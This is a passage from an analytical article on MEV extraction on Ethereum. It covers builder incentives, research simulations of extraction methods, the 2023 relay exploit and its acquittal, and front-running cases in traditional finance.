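The total is $49.4 million for the year, nearly half of what searchers paid. Sandwiches bring builders the most money but give them little reason to cheat, because searchers have already bid away most of the profit. Builders have the most reason to cheat on trades where searchers still keep much of the profit.

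These estimates depend heavily on γ, which nobody observed directly. The post assumes that searchers with valuable trades offer just enough to make copying unprofitable, so it infers γ from the share of their profits they pay. If searchers pay that share for some other reason, the estimates could be far off. $23.0 million of the total comes from trades in BuilderNet's blocks, where the hardware is supposed to prevent copying. That leaves about $26.4 million for builders that could have cheated.

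A builder that gets caught may lose its searchers, and with them its future income. In the post's model, honesty pays as long as

Δ ≤ p × π × δ / (1 − δ)

where Δ is the gain from defection, p is the chance of getting caught, π is the builder's monthly income from honest work and δ is the value today of a dollar received next month. For Beaverbuild, the post puts Δ at $10.1 million and π at $3.74 million. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, Beaverbuild should stay honest only if it values a dollar received a year from now at 65 cents or more. If the chance is 1%, the threshold is 96 cents. The post considers low chances realistic because a searcher whose trade has been copied may think it simply lost the auction.

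Two of the model's inputs need adjusting. The $3.74 million is what searchers paid Beaverbuild, before it paid proposers. If Beaverbuild kept the same share as builders did in early 2023, it would have only about $470,000 a month to lose, and the threshold at a 10% chance of getting caught would rise from 65 cents to 95. The $10.1 million is a whole year's gain, which no builder could collect at once. One month's gain would be about $840,000, and with both adjustments the threshold falls to 52 cents.

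That month's gain equals about a week of Beaverbuild's receipts but nearly two months of its estimated profit. A small profit margin therefore makes cheating more tempting, because the builder has less to lose. The temptation depends on how the extra gain from cheating compares with the future net profit the builder would lose if caught, and on the chance of being caught. The position's gross value is a better guide when its holder has no serious competitors, because the holder then doesn't have to pass the money on.

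## Does the value extracted grow with the extractor's skill?

In the earlier example, a builder that could reproduce 74% of the value of a searcher's $100,000 arbitrage gained $7,000 by copying the trade instead of accepting the searcher's $67,000 payment. If it could reproduce 84% and the payment stayed the same, cheating would gain it $17,000. A modest improvement in skill could therefore more than double the gain from cheating.

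Annual totals cannot show whether extractors are improving, because a total in dollars is the product of three quantities:

total = value available in ETH × share captured × price of ETH

Skill affects only the share of the available value that an extractor captures. The 7.2-fold rise in cross-venue trades could come from better searchers or just from more price gaps. The exchange rate alone can also change a total severalfold, as in the earlier example of Flashbots' first total.

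Researchers isolate the effect of skill by replaying past blocks to test how much a better method would have earned. The gains from better methods in the next four parts all come from such simulations.

### Two searches of the same 150 days

In *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols*, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2021) wrote two programs and ran both on the same 150 days of Ethereum's history (December 2019 to May 2020), with the same 25 tokens and 96 possible actions.

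The first program looks for loops of trades that end with more than they started with, which happens when the exchange rates around the loop multiply to more than 1. It gives each trade the weight −log(rate), so a profitable loop has weights that add up to less than zero, and a standard algorithm finds such loops quickly. The program then raises the amount traded until the profit stops growing. It found 4,103 ETH.

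The second program describes the platforms' rules in formal logic and uses a theorem prover to search for any profitable sequence of actions, whether or not it forms a loop. Zhou and colleagues used rules of thumb to cut the 7.4 billion possible sequences of two to five actions to 600. The program found 1,552 ETH.

The opportunities were identical, so the 2.6-fold difference comes from the method. But neither program was better at everything. In one block the prover found a trade worth 0.20 ETH, while the loop finder first took one worth 0.11 ETH, which destroyed the larger opportunity. The test compares the programs with each other rather than with real traders, and it assumes that no rival reacts.

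### Two attacks that could have earned more

On 15 February 2020, someone used a flash loan of 10,000 ETH to attack bZx, a platform that lent money for bets on prices, and made 1,194 ETH. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) reconstructs the attack.

1. It put up 5,500 ETH as collateral elsewhere and borrowed WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin.
2. It put 1,300 ETH into a leveraged bet at bZx. To place the bet, bZx bought WBTC on Uniswap, in an order so large that it paid three times the market price.
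3. The attacker sold its borrowed WBTC into the inflated market, repaid the flash loan, and bought WBTC back more cheaply over the next two days to recover its collateral.

The study kept these steps and calculated the best amounts for the first two, which took a computer about six milliseconds. It found that 2,470 ETH of collateral and a bet of 1,456 ETH would yield a profit of 2,779 ETH. On a copy of the blockchain, however, the largest bet that worked was 1,344 ETH. With the amounts adjusted, the flash-loan transaction earned 1,958 ETH. Adding the later buyback at the study's prices gives about 2,430 ETH, twice what the attacker made. The better plan also needed less collateral, so the attacker needed a better calculation rather than more money. A separate analysis, *Flashot* (2021), counts the profit differently but also finds that it could have been twice as large.

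A second attack on bZx three days later earned the attacker 2,381 ETH. The most profitable amounts would have earned 6,262 ETH, but that transaction would have needed more computation than a block could hold at the time. A version that fit in a block would have earned 4,167 ETH, 75% more than the attacker made.

Zhou and colleagues found that the first opportunity had been open for 69 days, and that its value peaked at 2,291 ETH about a day before anyone took it. However, they added the two necessary actions to their program after the attack revealed them, so the finding does not show that the program would have found the opportunity without that information.

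### From better amounts to new strategies

*Clockwork Finance* found that an arbitrage between two exchanges, which had earned 76 ETH, could have earned 123. It also tested how much value depends on finding the best order for a block's existing transactions. In blocks with up to nine relevant transactions, where the program could try every order, trying a random 1% of them usually found about 70% of the value. So for reordering alone, a much better search adds relatively little.

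More value could be extracted with transactions that nobody has thought of inserting. Babel, Javaheripi and colleagues (2023) built Lanturn, a program that proposes sequences of transactions, tests them in a simulated blockchain and learns from the results. On past data from four large applications, it consistently found more value than bots had taken, including through strategies that nobody had documented. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a broader move from hand-written rules towards machine learning and faster hardware. MEVisor, a newer program, runs many searches in parallel on graphics processors.

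*More to Extract* (Chen, Tang and Duan, 2026) looks at tokens whose contracts can change every holder's balance at once. Suppose a searcher buys 1,000 such tokens just before the contract raises all balances by 5%, which leaves it with 1,050. Some exchanges calculate prices from their own records of past trades, which don't include the increase, so the searcher can sell all 1,050 at nearly the old price. On an exchange that checks its actual balance, the price would fall and cancel the gain.

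Chen and colleagues wrote a program that searches for these trades. In a replay covering 7,030 pools, it made $2.28 million, ten times what real searchers had made from the same pools. Several of its most profitable strategies did not appear on the ledger. The ratio is so large partly because few searchers had looked in those pools, and it would presumably shrink if more did.

### Copying what others find

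A searcher can also get better at copying. The simple copying bots described earlier put their own address into someone else's transaction. Traders learned to stop them by writing contracts that reject any address but their own. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) presents a program called APE that gets around this defence. It finds the instructions that block the copy, makes a new version of the contract without them and checks that the result is profitable. This takes 0.07 seconds on average.

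Qin and colleagues tested both methods on 431 million Ethereum transactions from August 2021 to July 2022. Simple copying would have earned $13.87 million, and adding APE raised the total to $148.96 million. The comparison is perhaps the cleanest test of skill, because the transactions and the attacker's position were the same for both methods.

But most of the additional $135 million would have come from theft. Among APE's 100 most profitable targets, copies of known attacks account for $73.74 million and faulty contracts for another $31 million, nearly all of it from one contract. Arbitrage and liquidations account for only $8.66 million. Excluding those attacks and faulty contracts would reduce the combined total from roughly eleven times what simple copying would have earned to roughly three times, or about $44 million.

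The result also depends on the attacker's position. Qin and colleagues assumed a miner that sees every pending transaction and can always go first. People who said they were rescuing funds from an attack sent ten of their 12 transactions to miners privately, so an outsider could not have copied those ten in time, however good its software was.

| Source | What happened, or a simpler method | Better method | Ratio |
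|---|---|---|---|
| *Clockwork Finance*, one arbitrage | 76 ETH | 123 ETH | 1.6 |
| *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, second attack | 2,381 ETH | 4,167 ETH | 1.75 |
| The same study, first attack | 1,194 ETH | about 2,430 ETH | 2.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 150 days | 1,552 ETH | 4,103 ETH | 2.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7,030 pools | about $0.23 million | $2.28 million | 10 |
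| Qin and colleagues, one year | $13.87 million | $148.96 million | 10.7 |

Improving a known strategy roughly doubled the profit, while methods that opened up a new kind of target increased it about tenfold. Researchers chose these six cases because they expected to find a gap, so the ratios are probably higher than in a random sample.

### Why sandwich profits fell

Sandwich bots' business has shrunk, though they should have earned more each year if skill were all that mattered. Mizrach and Yoshida counted 125,829 sandwiches in October 2024, with fees of $7.89 million on the closing trades alone. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* gives costs of $1.40 million for a 30-day period around March 2026, and its average profit per attack implies about 62,000 attacks.

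Total payments fell by 82% in dollars, because the number of attacks halved, the payment per attack fell by 56% in ETH, and the price of ETH fell by almost a fifth. The 2026 figure includes more kinds of fees than the 2024 figure, so the true fall was probably larger.

A public dashboard seemed to show the opposite because it had mispriced the obscure tokens in three sandwich attacks. Those three accounted for 99% of the $4.75 million in profits it reported for the same 30 days. In one, the victim spent $1.44 and the dashboard reported a profit of $1.79 million. Correcting the three reduces the average profit from about $76 per attack to less than $1.

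Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) found a similar decline in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I*. They work for Greenfield, an investment firm with a stake in the parent company of the builder Titan, but they used public data. In early 2024, sandwiches accounted for over 60% of what the main kinds of MEV searcher paid for priority. That share fell steadily as users moved to private routes, which by mid-2026 carried 92% of trading volume on Ethereum's exchanges.

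The opportunity had shrunk because the bots could see fewer orders, not because they had become worse at sandwiching. Private routes are not completely safe, but attacks on them seem to be few. Mancino and Rezzoli found 2,932 sandwich attacks on privately routed trades over two months, a small number compared with the total for October 2024.

In the weeks before August 2026, the sandwich share rose again to between 35% and 51%. Most volume was still private, so a return to the public mempool probably doesn't explain the rise. New competitors had entered the market, which would push up payments even if the bots extracted no more from users. But searchers were already paying out most of their sandwich profits, so competition can explain only part of a large increase.

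### One bot's share of a shrinking market

The bot jaredfromsubway.eth reportedly carried out about 70% of Ethereum's sandwich attacks from November 2024 to October 2025. This suggests that skill, or at least scale and experience, largely determined who won. But the market still shrank while the bot dominated it. A better searcher can earn more by taking trades from rivals, without increasing users' losses.

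The bot's profits are harder to establish than its market share. Rosenmayr and Samadi list it as one of the two largest spenders on priority over 45 days in the spring of 2026, when it apparently spent more than $2.4 million. If that was 80% to 89% of its revenue, the range calculated earlier for sandwiches, it kept roughly $300,000 to $600,000. This estimate is rough because the bot's margins may differ from the average.

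In June 2026 it reportedly lost about $7.5 million to someone who exploited its automation. At the rate just estimated, that would be one and a half to three years of profit. A bot that trades without human approval relies entirely on its own rules, so anyone who works out those rules can design a trade that the bot will accept and lose money on. Past earnings may therefore overstate what an automated extractor can expect to keep.

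### AI agents as searchers and targets

*When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) models agents that look for price gaps between blockchains while attackers try to exploit the agents.

Ye and colleagues found that, in 23,000 trades, the price of ETH differed by an average of 0.044% between Ethereum and Arbitrum and by 0.013% between Arbitrum and another rollup, Base. The Ethereum figure comes from only 28 minutes of one day. They calculate that a $10,000 trade between the two rollups would be profitable 63% of the time at a cost of $0.70. That cost cannot include the exchanges' own fees, which would total at least $2 for the two trades required. The average gap is worth only $1.30 on a trade of that size, so many of these opportunities probably don't exist in practice.

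The "agent" is a short learning rule that favours routes that have worked before. It earned an average of $2,627 over 180 simulated days, but beat a simple rule of picking the best-looking trade in only 57 of 100 runs. This is weak evidence that learning helps, and it doesn't show how much a modern AI model would earn.

Ye and colleagues simulate an attacker who watches an agent's last 20 trades and predicts when and where it will trade next. If the agent behaves regularly, the attacker is always right. When they add randomness to the agent's timing, trade sizes and routes, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker's accuracy falls to 54.2% at a level of 0.4 and 29.3% at 0.6.

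The paper concludes that moderate randomisation cuts agents' exposure by more than half at a modest cost in profit. At a randomisation level of 0.4, the reduction is slightly less than half, and it is in correct predictions rather than money lost. The simulated attacker also uses simple rules, and a more skilled one might still find a pattern. Randomness doesn't protect against someone who can read the agent's order before it executes, because that person doesn't need to predict it.

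### Is there a ceiling?

For some narrow problems, mathematicians can prove an upper limit on extractable value. Mancino and Sevim describe work by Bartoletti and colleagues, who used the proof checker Lean to verify such limits, including the one for the best possible sandwich. In the worked example at the start, no extractor, however skilled, could take more than 2,098 USDC by sandwiching an order with a 2% tolerance.

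Such a proof holds only for the actions it includes. A new token, exchange or lending contract can create strategies outside it, and most of the tenfold gains above came from targets that earlier searchers had overlooked or could not reach. The largest sum anyone has taken from a position reflects the abilities of past extractors, so it does not limit what a better one could take. For example, the second bZx attack came within three days of the first and took twice as much from the same platform.

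## What happened when a validator turned on the sandwich bots in April 2023?

Late on 2 April 2023, the proposer of a single Ethereum block took about $20 million from several sandwich bots, or roughly 10,800 ETH at that spring's price of about $1,850. The largest payment to a proposer in the January 2026 sample was 69 ETH. This proposer took far more because it baited the bots into risking millions of dollars and then broke up the sequence of trades that was supposed to protect them.

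The fullest account is Flashbots' *Post mortem*. Flashbots was explaining a bug in relay software it maintained, but later accounts by other researchers agree on the main points.

### The trap

The attacker registered a validator on 16 March, using an account funded with ETH from Aztec, a privacy service, and waited for its turn to propose a block. The attacker had up to about 13 minutes' notice. The timing mattered because the bots had to respond to the bait in the attacker's own block.

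1. The attacker sent orders to the public mempool with no slippage limit, which meant that they would execute at any price. There were eight of them, according to the court opinion described by Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*.
2. Several bots built sandwiches around the orders and sent them to a builder called builder0x69. The builder put them in a block and passed it to a relay called Ultra Sound.
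3. At 11:29 pm UTC, the attacker asked the relay for the block's header. It set two of the header's fields to zero, one identifying the previous block and the other summarising the state of the ledger, and signed the result.
4. The relay did not check those fields. It tried to publish the block, and its own computers on the network rejected the block as invalid. The relay sent the attacker the full contents anyway.
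5. The attacker used the bots' transactions to build a different block, with the sandwiches broken up, and published it.

The attacker couldn't alter the bots' signed transactions, but it could leave some out and put its own trades between the others. The pool from the first worked example shows why this was so profitable. Suppose the bait is an order to spend 100,000 USDC with a tolerance of 50%. The bot's best sandwich starts with an 848,707 USDC purchase and should gain 51,220 USDC.

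The attacker includes that purchase, which gets the bot 297.93 ETH and roughly doubles the pool's price. It leaves out the bait order and the bot's closing sale. Then it sells the pool 297.93 ETH of its own, which costs 595,854 USDC elsewhere, and collects 848,707. The attacker gains 252,853 USDC. The bot loses the same amount, about five times what it hoped to earn, because it now holds ETH for which it paid far too much. Fees aside,

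bot's loss = a² / (X + a)

where a is the bot's purchase and X is the USDC in the pool beforehand. When a is much larger than X, the bot loses nearly everything it put in. The real bait orders had no slippage limit, so a bigger first purchase always promised a bigger gain, before fees, and the bots had a reason to commit as much capital as they could.

In an example Chowdhary gives from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens. If this was an ordinary constant-product pool, it must have held only about $8 of each token. Flashbots describes the pools as having relatively high liquidity, but that can't have been true of this one.

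### Whom the bots were trusting

The bots' operators risked millions of dollars for much smaller profits because they believed nobody could separate their purchases from their sales. They relied on the builder to keep each bundle in sequence, and builder0x69 did so. The builder relied on the relay to hide the block until the proposer had committed to it. The relay treated a signed header as that commitment, but the attacker signed a header that no valid block could match, so the signature did not commit the attacker to any block.

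The protocol slashes a proposer that signs one block and then publishes another. Normally, the second block also has to overtake the relay's, which has a head start. Here, the network had already rejected the relay's block because its header was invalid, so the attacker's block was the only one left.

The bots' owners had no agreement with the proposer. They relied on software to prevent cheating and on a deposit to make it unprofitable.

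### A penalty of one ETH

Sproul's *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC* gives the usual slashing penalty at the time as about 1 ETH. The ETH price of $1,850 used here comes from Sproul's valuation of 380 validators' stakes at about $22.5 million. US prosecutors later put the theft at $25 million rather than $20 million, which hardly changes the comparison.

| Deposit or penalty | ETH | Value | $20 million as a multiple | $25 million as a multiple |
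|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual slashing penalty in 2023 | 1 | $1,850 | 10,800 | 13,500 |
| A validator's whole stake in 2023 | 32 | $59,200 | 338 | 422 |
| Largest stake a validator can hold since 2025 | 2,048 | $3.8 million | 5.3 | 6.6 |

Better detection would not have helped, because two signatures for the same turn are already public proof of the offence. The attacker could be nearly certain of the penalty and still come out ahead. It also had little future income to lose. At 3.2 blocks a year and a mean payment of 0.12 ETH, a single validator would need about 28,000 years to earn as much from the auction as the attacker stole. Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* suggests that developers could consider changing the penalty, but warns that even losing all 32 ETH might not deter a proposer when the opportunity is very large.

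Past payments would not have shown how large a deposit was needed. The bids for this block would have reflected the profit the bots hoped to make from the bait, but the attacker took the much larger sums the bots had put at risk.

A forecast based on the heavy tail would also have underestimated the danger. If the power law for payments in 2023, with an exponent of 1.3, held for values this large (which is doubtful), about one block in 21 million would be worth 10,800 ETH or more. The whole network would produce one roughly every eight years, and a single validator would wait more than six million years to propose one. The attacker proposed one 17 days after registering because it created the opportunity itself.

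### The repairs, and what they broke

The first public report came nearly seven hours after the theft. The relay's operators shut down the relay about an hour and a half later. Most other relays had the same flaw, and Flashbots switched off its own relay before releasing a patch at 10:06 am UTC. A patched relay sends a proposer the contents of a block only after successfully publishing the block.

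That evening, the Ultra Sound and Flashbots teams found another weakness. A proposer with two turns in a row could request the first block too late for it to be published, then read its contents and exploit them in the second block. Relays began refusing requests that arrived more than two seconds into the 12-second slot. Some honest validators then missed their turns, so the relays extended the limit to three seconds.

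Flashbots admits that a relay can't tell a dishonest late request from an honest one. An honest proposer may be late because waiting a little usually brings a higher bid, or because it is far from the relay.

Paradigm lists five changes that developers made in the days after the theft. Relays checked proposers against a list of known offenders, checked whether they had already released a block for that slot, and waited a random time of up to half a second before publishing. The computers that published the relays' blocks began validating each block first and looking for a conflicting one.

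Each of these steps took time, and validators vote on a block four seconds into its slot. If most of them haven't seen it by then, they vote for the previous block. Ethereum's developers had just introduced software that let the next proposer discard a late block with less than 20% of the votes. Before these changes, a proposer could usually send its signature three seconds into the slot safely. Now the relay's checks could delay the block past the deadline, and the next proposer might discard it.

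In the worst hour, the network discarded 13 blocks, or 4.3%, about five times the normal rate. Flashbots' *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) reports that missed slots caused by late proposals rose from roughly one an hour to several. At the mean payment, losing 13 blocks would have directly cost their proposers only about 1.6 ETH in total. Paradigm was concerned that discarded blocks slow the network and make recent transactions less certain to stand. Developers reversed many of the changes, including the random delay, and kept the two checks made just before publication.

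### The attacks that remained possible

The patch stopped proposers from using an invalid header but not from signing twice. *Equivocation attacks in mev-boost and ePBS* (D'Amato and Neuder, 2023) describes a more general attack. The proposer signs a valid header, waits for the relay to publish the block, copies its transactions into a rival block and tries to win the rival more votes than the original. This is harder because the relay's block has a head start, but relays alone could not prevent it.

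Sproul found that the attacker could improve its odds by first sending out a vote for its rival block. Computers on the network normally ignore a second block for the same slot, but those that did not recognise the block named in the vote would ask for a copy. Several common programs would then favour that block because it arrived last.

The attack required one of the attacker's other validators to have a particular voting role in the same slot. An attacker would need about 380 validators for an even chance of that when its turn came. Sproul points out that their stakes would be worth $22.5 million, uncomfortably close to what the thief had just taken. The attacker could later withdraw most of that money, so the main obstacle was raising it. Sproul's team, which maintains one of those programs, released a fix on 20 April, and most users had installed it by 10 May.

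Miller's *Disclosure* recounts that on 21 April someone emailed Miller and two other researchers, claimed responsibility for the theft and offered to reveal another weakness. In return, the sender wanted to be called "low carb crusader" instead of names like "sandwich the ripper". The next day the sender proved control of the relevant account with a cryptographic signature.

The weakness was that relays would release a block before its slot had begun. Some of the network's computers accepted the early block but held it back until the slot started. In the meantime, the proposer could read it, build a rival block and prepare to send the rival directly to well-placed computers. Flashbots had a fix running nine hours after receiving the details, and the other relays followed over the next few days. Miller reports that nobody had ever used the method, but the evidence comes from Flashbots' own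 relay logs.

A similar flaw appeared in November 2024 in Helix, the software behind Titan's relay. Asymmetric Research's *Corrupt Commitments* traces it to an Ethereum upgrade that added a new kind of data to blocks. After the upgrade, a proposer had to return cryptographic commitments to that data along with its signed header. Flashbots' software compared these commitments with the builder's originals, but Helix did not. A proposer could change the commitments, making the relay's block invalid, and still receive the block's contents, apparently without risking a slashing penalty.

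Only proposers that Titan's relay trusted could have done this, because the relay sent them the block's contents even when publication failed, while others would have received an error message. Asymmetric Research reported the problem on 23 November, and Titan's developers had deployed a fix by the evening of 25 November. There is no sign that anyone exploited the problem. But 19 months after the theft, a major relay had repeated the original mistake of releasing a block without checking everything the proposer sent back.

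### Was it fraud?

In May 2024, US prosecutors charged the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Each count carried a maximum sentence of 20 years. The US Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* says nobody had faced charges for such a scheme before. It alleges that the brothers planned for months, set up shell companies, refused requests to return the money and searched online for extradition procedures.

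If true, those allegations suggest that the brothers expected trouble. But to prove wire fraud, the prosecutors also had to identify a material misrepresentation, roughly a false statement that could influence the recipient's decision.

The prosecutors' main theory was that anyone acting as a validator implicitly promises to behave like an honest one. They also argued that the bait orders and the false header were a "bait and switch", according to Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*. The defence compared the scheme to stealing a base in baseball, a trick the rules allow. It also argued that the bots' owners were hardly innocent, since they made their living by sandwiching other people's trades.

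One of those owners, David Yakira, the chief executive of Savannah Technologies, testified, "You go to bed with $14 million, you wake up with nothing" (Insurance Journal, 2025). After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, the jurors could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. One juror said afterwards that the jury had agreed on the facts but struggled to apply the law to them.

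The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, then filed a brief supporting an acquittal. It argued that Ethereum has no terms of use and that validators agree to no code of conduct when they join. The protocol uses rewards and penalties to guide validators, on the assumption that they will act in their own interest. Punishing them for breaking an unwritten code, the Fund argued, would deny them fair warning of what the law forbids.

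Prosecutors had compared the case to spoofing, in which a trader places orders while secretly intending to cancel them. The brief replied that traders on regulated exchanges agree to rules against spoofing, so placing an order there does imply a promise of good faith.

This is a strong argument about criminal law, but it makes the size of the penalty much more important. If a validator's only obligations are economic, then 1 ETH was the price of signing twice, and Ethereum had set it far too low. The argument also applies equally to the bots and the brothers. The brief cites Vitalik Buterin's remark that if code is law, both sides were "playing a fair game".

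### What the acquittal decided

Judge Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. Clarke wrote that the two false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them. The scheme was not fraud, even if it "frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost. The money laundering charge also failed, because it depended on the proceeds of the alleged fraud. Clarke closed the case without a retrial.

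On this reasoning, the relay's failure to check the header, which made the theft possible, also helped to defeat the fraud charge. Arguably, the header as a whole did influence the relay, which would have released nothing without a signature. But the signature was genuine, and calling it a lie requires adding a promise not to sign anything else, which returns to the theory of the honest validator.

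Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that crypto lawyers welcomed the ruling because it rejected that theory. One of them, Peter Van Valkenburgh of the advocacy group Coin Center, had worried that the government would "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators".

Clarke considered only whether the trial evidence could support the charges, so the decision doesn't establish that whatever the code permits is legal. Clarke expressly did not decide whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". Prosecutors might charge a similar scheme under another law, and other trial judges don't have to follow Clarke's reasoning.

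The ruling also depended on where the trades took place. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, Clarke noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". If an operator required participants to accept written rules against reordering one another's trades, prosecutors could point to an explicit promise. Whether a court would treat breaking that promise as fraud, or only as a breach of contract, would still depend on what the participant intended when agreeing to it.

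## What did brokers and market makers earn from similar positions before crypto?

Stock exchanges and banks have long had the kind of rules that Judge Clarke found missing on Ethereum, but people in privileged positions there have still profited at their clients' expense. In the three cases below, firms gained between $46 million and $158 million, and regulators or prosecutors took no public action until at least five years after the first trades. Much larger sums change hands every year through two practices that are legal in the US. Market makers pay brokers for their customers' orders, and fast trading firms race to trade on outdated prices.

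### Trading ahead of clients

Around 2000, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) assigned every stock to a specialist, a trader who ran its auction. The specialist saw customers' orders on a screen and could match them with each other or fill them from the account of the specialist's own firm. The rules allowed specialists to trade for their firm only when necessary to keep the market orderly, and never when two customers' orders could fill each other.

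Suppose one customer wants to sell 1,000 shares and another wants to buy 1,000. An honest specialist matches their orders at, say, $20.03. In a practice called interpositioning, a dishonest specialist instead buys from the seller at $20.00, sells to the buyer at $20.05 and keeps the $50 difference.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that specialists at all seven firms on the trading floor traded ahead of customers in this or other ways between 1999 and 2003. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) puts customers' losses at over $158 million. The firms agreed to give up that amount and pay $90 million in penalties. Five of them, whose settlements the SEC (2004) had announced the year before, paid most of the money. At the exchange's 2003 trading volume of $38.5 billion a day, customers lost about 3 cents for every $10,000 traded.

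The small size of each gain helped conceal the practice. The exchange's software flagged a trade only if the customer's order had been on the screen for a minimum time, initially 90 seconds. Until June 2002 it also ignored trades when the gap between the specialist's buying and selling prices was below 6.25 cents, although stocks had been trading in one-cent steps for nearly a year and a half. Analysts usually reviewed one randomly chosen day a month.

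The software still produced almost 4,000 alerts in four years, and analysts passed about 200 of them to investigators. The investigators dropped one case because the customer had lost only $37, wrongly assuming that specialists would not knowingly break the rules for so little. Their 24 fines over those four years totaled about $17,500. An internal study revealed the extent of the problem in December 2002. According to Courthouse News, fourteen specialist firms later agreed to pay another $70 million over similar trading between 1999 and 2005.

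The HSBC case involved a few very large orders instead. The oil company Cairn Energy hired the bank in October 2011 for a large currency exchange. On 7 December it told HSBC to convert about $3.5 billion into pounds at that day's 3 pm "fix", a benchmark calculated from trades in the minute around the hour. HSBC's profit was the difference between the fix and what it had paid for the pounds. It therefore gained by buying early, and by buying heavily just before 3 pm, which pushed up the price Cairn paid.

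HSBC bought more than half of the 2.25 billion pounds in the last six minutes, and the pound reached its highest price of the day at the fix. When Cairn asked about the spike, an HSBC trader said the Russian central bank had been buying. According to the US Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc Agrees to Pay More Than $100 Million*, the bank admitted to making about $8 million from this order, roughly 0.2% of its value, and $38.4 million from another client's order in March 2010.

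In 2017 a jury convicted Mark Johnson, who ran HSBC's currency trading desk, of fraud, and he served two years in prison. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the main legal theory behind the conviction, that depriving a client of important information is itself fraud. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit then overturned the conviction in *Johnson v. United States* (2025).

Prosecutors had also argued that Johnson misused Cairn's confidential information. The court thought this argument was weak because, under the contract, HSBC was trading for itself and was not Cairn's adviser. A broker who acts as a client's agent may not trade ahead of the client, but no such rule applies when a bank sells currency from its own stock. HSBC also had to buy pounds before the fix so that it could sell them to Cairn, which made it hard to tell necessary buying from buying that exploited Cairn's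 order. Even so, the court saw strong grounds to infer that Johnson had deliberately pushed up the price.

Between June 2018 and August 2021, two Morgan Stanley employees abused early information about block trades by passing it to favoured investors. In a block trade, a large investor wants to sell millions of shares at once, and a bank may buy them all at a discount and resell them. Sellers usually insist on secrecy because the price may fall if other traders expect the sale. The favoured investors bet on that fall by selling the stock short, then bought shares from the block to close their positions. The bank could bid for the block knowing that it already had a buyer for part of it.

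According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024), the bank bought 10.63 million shares of the shipping company Star Bulk at $21.05 in May 2021, offered them at $21.40 and made $3.7 million. An investment firm that had sold 1.35 million Star Bulk shares short during the previous week bought 2 million of the offered shares.

Morgan Stanley made $138.3 million on 28 trades of this kind, an average of $4.9 million. It would probably have earned some of that without the leaks, so the total overstates the gain from the abuse. The *Non-Prosecution Agreement with Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2024) provides only $64.0 million in compensation for the sellers.

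The bank's software flagged a suspicious short position that its traders took while colleagues were negotiating to buy a block of shares. Staff reviewed the alert almost a year later and dismissed it. They reasoned that the bank had completed the purchase after the market closed, so nobody could have traded on the information during market hours.

| Case | Gain ($ million) | Penalty ($ million) | Time from first trades to charges or settlement | Chance of being caught that makes cheating unprofitable |
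|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE specialists | 158 | 90 | about 5 years | 64% |
| HSBC | 46.4 | 63.1 | about 6½ years | 42% |
| Morgan Stanley | 138.3 | 83 | about 5½ years | 62% |

The last column assumes that a firm gives up its gain G and pays a penalty F if it gets caught, and keeps G otherwise. Cheating then has a negative expected value only if the chance of getting caught exceeds G / (G + F). This calculation leaves out interest, legal costs, lost business and punishment of individuals. Passi, the former head of Morgan Stanley's desk, for example, paid $250,000 and accepted restrictions on working in the industry (SEC, 2024). Nobody knows the chance of getting caught, but at the NYSE before 2002 it must have been far below 64%, so the penalties alone would not have deterred a specialist firm that understood how the surveillance worked.

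### Why market makers pay for customers' orders

A market maker earns money by selling at a slightly higher price than it buys at, and loses money when it trades with someone who knows where the price is going. On an exchange it can't easily tell which traders know this, so its prices must cover the losses. Private investors rarely know more than the market does. A market maker that trades only with them can offer better prices and still make a profit, so it is willing to pay brokers to send it these investors' orders. These payments, called payment for order flow, resemble builders' deals for exclusive order flow on Ethereum.

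Suppose a customer wants to buy 100 shares when the best exchange prices are $258.80 for sellers and $258.90 for buyers. These prices come from a presentation by Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2024), *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*.

1. The midpoint, $258.85, is a reasonable estimate of what a share is worth. On an exchange, the customer would pay $258.90 per share, or $5 above the midpoint for the whole order.
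2. The broker sends the order to a market maker, which sells the shares at $258.87. The customer saves $3 compared with the exchange, a benefit called price improvement.
3. The market maker pays the broker 0.2 cents a share, or $0.20.
4. If the market maker can replace the shares at the midpoint, it keeps $1.80.

If the customer is well informed and the midpoint rises by 10 cents first, the market maker loses $8.20 instead, so it breaks even when 18% of its customers are that well informed. At the exchange's price, with no payment to a broker, it would break even at 50%. The difference shows how much a market maker can give away if it receives only the safer orders.

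The market maker and the broker can split that benefit between the broker and its customers however they like. At least one market maker told the broker Robinhood that large brokers typically got 80% for their customers as price improvement and 20% for themselves as payments. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse, with 20% for customers and 80% for itself. When one market maker refused to keep paying that rate in 2017, Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

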